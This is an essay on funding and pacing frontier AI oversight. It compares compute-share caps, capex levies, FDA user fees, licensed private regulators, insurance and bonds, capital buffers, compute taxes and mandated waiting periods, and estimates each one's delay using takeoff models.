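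*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, proposes capping capability research at 15 per cent of a developer's compute. The rest could serve customers or go to safety. Developers would report how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. By Gan's equations, cutting the research share from 50 to 15 per cent causes a delay of 7.4 months. A developer that also doubled its total compute would recover more than half of that time, so even a cap on shares is weaker when developers can afford more compute.

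A duty could also start small and grow with capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, would require 25 per cent of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 31 points above the record set in November. The 25 per cent figure is based on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence of how much AI safety research needs.

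### A levy to pay for evaluators

The EU already makes large online platforms pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can charge each platform up to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. Meta, which challenged the fee in court, complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however much supervision they needed. A levy on profits would have the same flaw in frontier AI, because OpenAI would pay nothing while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter.

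A levy on capital expenditure would avoid this. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, so a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

0.001 × $740 billion = $740 million

A 0.1 per cent levy on hyperscalers' capex would raise about $740 million a year, roughly nine times the $84 million that IFP estimates a fully equipped CAISI would need annually. A rate of about 11 cents on every $1,000 would cover that need. If the levy applied only to the three quarters of capex tied directly to AI, 0.1 per cent would still raise $555 million. Legislators could instead charge frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on compute, so a 0.1 per cent levy on that spending would raise about $90 million.

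The revenue would grow with the industry, unlike the UK institute's flat budget. The same levy on the four hyperscalers would have raised about $150 million in 2023. The revenue would also fall in a slump, so evaluators would need to save some of it in good years.

A levy this small would barely slow developers down. If the hyperscalers passed all of it on to a developer with a fixed budget, Gan's takeoff period would last about four hours longer. Any benefit has to come from faster oversight. Money speeds up only some steps of an evaluation, so a levy would help most if evaluators used it to prepare tests and train staff before a model arrives.

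IFP expects that research on tests for hidden backdoors could benefit from many more people, though much of it could be done outside government. A levy that raised $740 million would leave $656 million after paying for CAISI. Some of this could fund independent evaluators, which would then depend less on fees from the developers they assess.

The US government could find $84 million without a levy, however. According to IFP, the standards institute that houses CAISI has a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support the institute's work. Both routes depend on continued goodwill, whereas a levy written into law would bring in money every year. But a levy would not stop a White House from dismissing the centre's director or blocking its reports.

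### What happened when drug companies paid for reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Before then, reviews often took more than two years. The act let the agency use the fees to hire hundreds of reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines, with a goal of reviewing 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months by 1997. Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money by allowing them only if the agency's ordinary funding met a minimum.

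The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that extra staff mattered more than where the money came from. Their finding supports giving AI evaluators larger budgets, but it does not show that developers must fund them.

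The evidence on safety is mixed. The Accountability Office found that manufacturers withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after it. A longer follow-up by Cassie Frank and colleagues, published in 2014, found that within 16 years of approval, about 21 per cent of drugs from before the law had been withdrawn or given a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with 27 per cent of drugs from after it. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the fees from the effects of other changes, such as closer monitoring of side effects.

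In 2008, Carpenter and two other colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected it but stood by their conclusion. Their finding suggests that the deadlines did more harm than the fees. Faster approval may still have done more good than harm overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that year that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

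Critics also worry that an agency will favour the companies that fund it. Fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its goals with the industry before Congress renews the law every five years. The original law did not let the agency spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress relaxed this restriction slightly in 2002 and much further in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx over heart risks. However, a company pays for a review even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it.

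Drug companies accepted the fees because they cannot sell a new drug without approval, and an earlier decision brings earlier sales. Most frontier developers can release a model without approval, so they gain little from faster evaluators and would probably pay only if the law required it. To keep reviewers from being rushed, an AI law should also guarantee them a minimum time with the model, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, rather than copy the FDA's deadlines, which set a maximum.

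The drug fee also shows why a charge should scale with the size of the company. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, although a small company can get a waiver for its first one. That sum would be trivial for OpenAI but would be half the cost of the final training run for the low-cost laboratory in the previous section.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments can also require developers to pay private companies for oversight. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a regulatory market in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In such a market, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators,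 which compete by finding better or cheaper methods.

Private regulators could pay more than government salary scales allow and grow as their customers do, which could shorten the delays in noticing and testing. Decisions would also take less time if a private regulator could order changes under its licence without waiting for a legislature.

A developer might choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to many risky ones. The pressure to be lenient could be even stronger in frontier AI, where a private regulator might have only five or six possible customers and could go out of business after losing one.

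An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. A levy on AI developers could fund a similar pool. But a judgement about an AI model is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, so checks on AI auditors would catch less.

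The government would also need a way to act on what private regulators find. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, how they tested it and what risks they knew of. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before paying to use it, so the government could quickly stop its commercial use by suspending the registration. The register would place little burden on small developers. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to register should also cover models that a company uses only internally.

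### Insurance and bonds

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that developers should have to carry liability insurance, with higher coverage required for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge less to those that take better precautions.

Insurance gives a developer more reason to reduce risk when it covers more of the damage the developer could cause. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Insurance for the full amount would cost at least $100 million a year. If better controls halve the risk, the premium can fall by $50 million, so controls that cost $20 million are worth buying. If the policy covers only $1 billion, the same controls save only $5 million in premiums, and a developer that would go bankrupt before paying for the rest of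 the damage has little financial reason to buy them.

Companies in an industry can share the cost of a large accident, as US nuclear reactor owners do. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Reactor owners therefore have a reason to care about each other's safety. A similar shared fund could give AI developers a reason to report a careless rival, which would help overseers notice problems sooner.

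Even $16 billion would be far too little for the disasters that worry AI researchers most. Weil proposes making developers pay for large risks when they cause small accidents. If a $100 million accident revealed that a developer had also run a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. This gives developers a reason to be careful before a catastrophe, while damages can still be collected. However, the court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

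With a bond, by contrast, the company puts up the money first. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to guarantee, before they dig, the cost of restoring the land. A frontier developer could post a bond before a large training run and forfeit the money if it broke its safety commitments. Overseers would then know about the run before it started. At a financing cost of 5 per cent, a $500 million bond costs $25 million a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but the low-cost laboratory, with $200 million a year for all its research, could not post the bond.

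Many coal states let large companies promise to pay out of their own funds because they looked financially strong. When coal prices fell, three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. A frontier developer can look just as strong while investors are enthusiastic, so its bond should be in cash or come from an independent guarantor.

### Capital buffers

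Banks must have more of their shareholders' money at risk as they lend more. If an AI law applied banks' 8 per cent minimum to a year's compute spending, a developer that spent $40 billion would need $3.2 billion in capital, a small fraction of the cash Anthropic has on hand. Such a rule would not slow the richest companies, and the 8 per cent figure has no particular connection to how dangerous a model is.

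A buffer could be more useful for helping a developer survive a delay. The developer in the earlier example owes $30 billion a year for compute and earns $20 billion after its other costs. Suppose it had to keep six months of compute payments, or $15 billion, in reserve. If a regulator stopped it from releasing a new model and its earnings fell by half, it would lose $20 billion a year, and the reserve would last nine months. A company in a race probably would not use the reserve to delay a release voluntarily, but a regulator might be quicker to order a delay if it knew that the order would not bankrupt the company.

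Bank regulators can also raise capital requirements by up to 2.5 percentage points when lending is booming and lower them in a slump. A reserve requirement for AI developers could likewise rise when investors are generous, which is when developers would find it easiest to comply.

Reserves and bonds tie up money that a start-up needs for research, so they would keep some companies out of the market. This is bad for competition, but it could slow the race, since two developers race less hard than three in Gan's model. The remaining companies would have more power over customers and governments, and regulators might find it harder to restrict them.

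### A tax on compute

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Such a tax could raise far more than evaluators need. A 10 per cent tax on the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $5 billion. The tax would also make development more expensive, which could slow developers.

The table applies Gan's racing model to a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute. The second column shows how much longer the takeoff period lasts if the developer's budget is fixed. The third shows how much extra money it would need each year, at its starting size, to avoid any delay.

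| Obligation | Delay with a fixed budget | Extra money needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of 0.1% | 4 hours | $10 million |
| Tax of 10% | 16 days | $1 billion |
| Tax of 100% | 4.1 months | $10 billion |

Only a very high tax would give overseers much more time, and investors can cancel that effect by covering the cost. Even a developer with a fixed budget might not slow down while chips are scarce. If factories cannot make more chips and buyers already want more than they can get, a tax may raise money mostly from the chip sellers' profits and do little to slow AI, because developers would end up with as much compute as before.

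More expensive compute does not always make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that spend on both performance and safety. When the developers are evenly matched, a tax that raises the price of compute improves safety only if performance scales faster than safety. If safety scales faster, the tax does more harm than good. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer could make a disaster as unlikely as desired, but subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes matters worse. A government that exempted a favoured company from a compute tax could therefore increase the danger.

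A country that taxes compute when its neighbours don't may also lose data centres to them. It could instead tax the developer's use of compute wherever the chips are, but it would then need reliable reports of compute use abroad.

### Making developers wait

Some proposals limit how soon a developer may act, however much it spends. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding.

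Sixty days include about 42 working days, twice the number given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice. If evaluators had access from the first day, they could finish a thorough assessment before the model began to speed up research. The proposal limits only research use, so the developer would not have to delay sales to customers.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, linked the shorter period to pressure from investors. But the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors did not seem alarmed. Fourteen days include only ten working days, which leaves evaluators no time for new tests.

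*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time such waits would gain. Both use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
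|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

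Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay still had some value for safety. According to The Straits Times, it let Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

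Critics think these waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models lead to an AI nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do.

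Amodei replies to such demands that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the United States may have more room to slow down than he suggests. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Neither point would justify an unlimited delay, since China can build more data centres and make its own discoveries.

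A waiting period treats rich and poor developers more equally than a charge does, because it delays every company at the frontier by the same number of days. It doesn't delay smaller companies that train less capable models. Money still helps a little, because a rich developer can run more copies of its previous model while it waits.

The main difficulty is checking that developers comply. A developer could secretly run its new model on unmonitored chips to do research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a rule about time needs audited reports of how a developer uses its compute. Auditors would have to cover all of the developer's important data centres, and a levy could fund their work.
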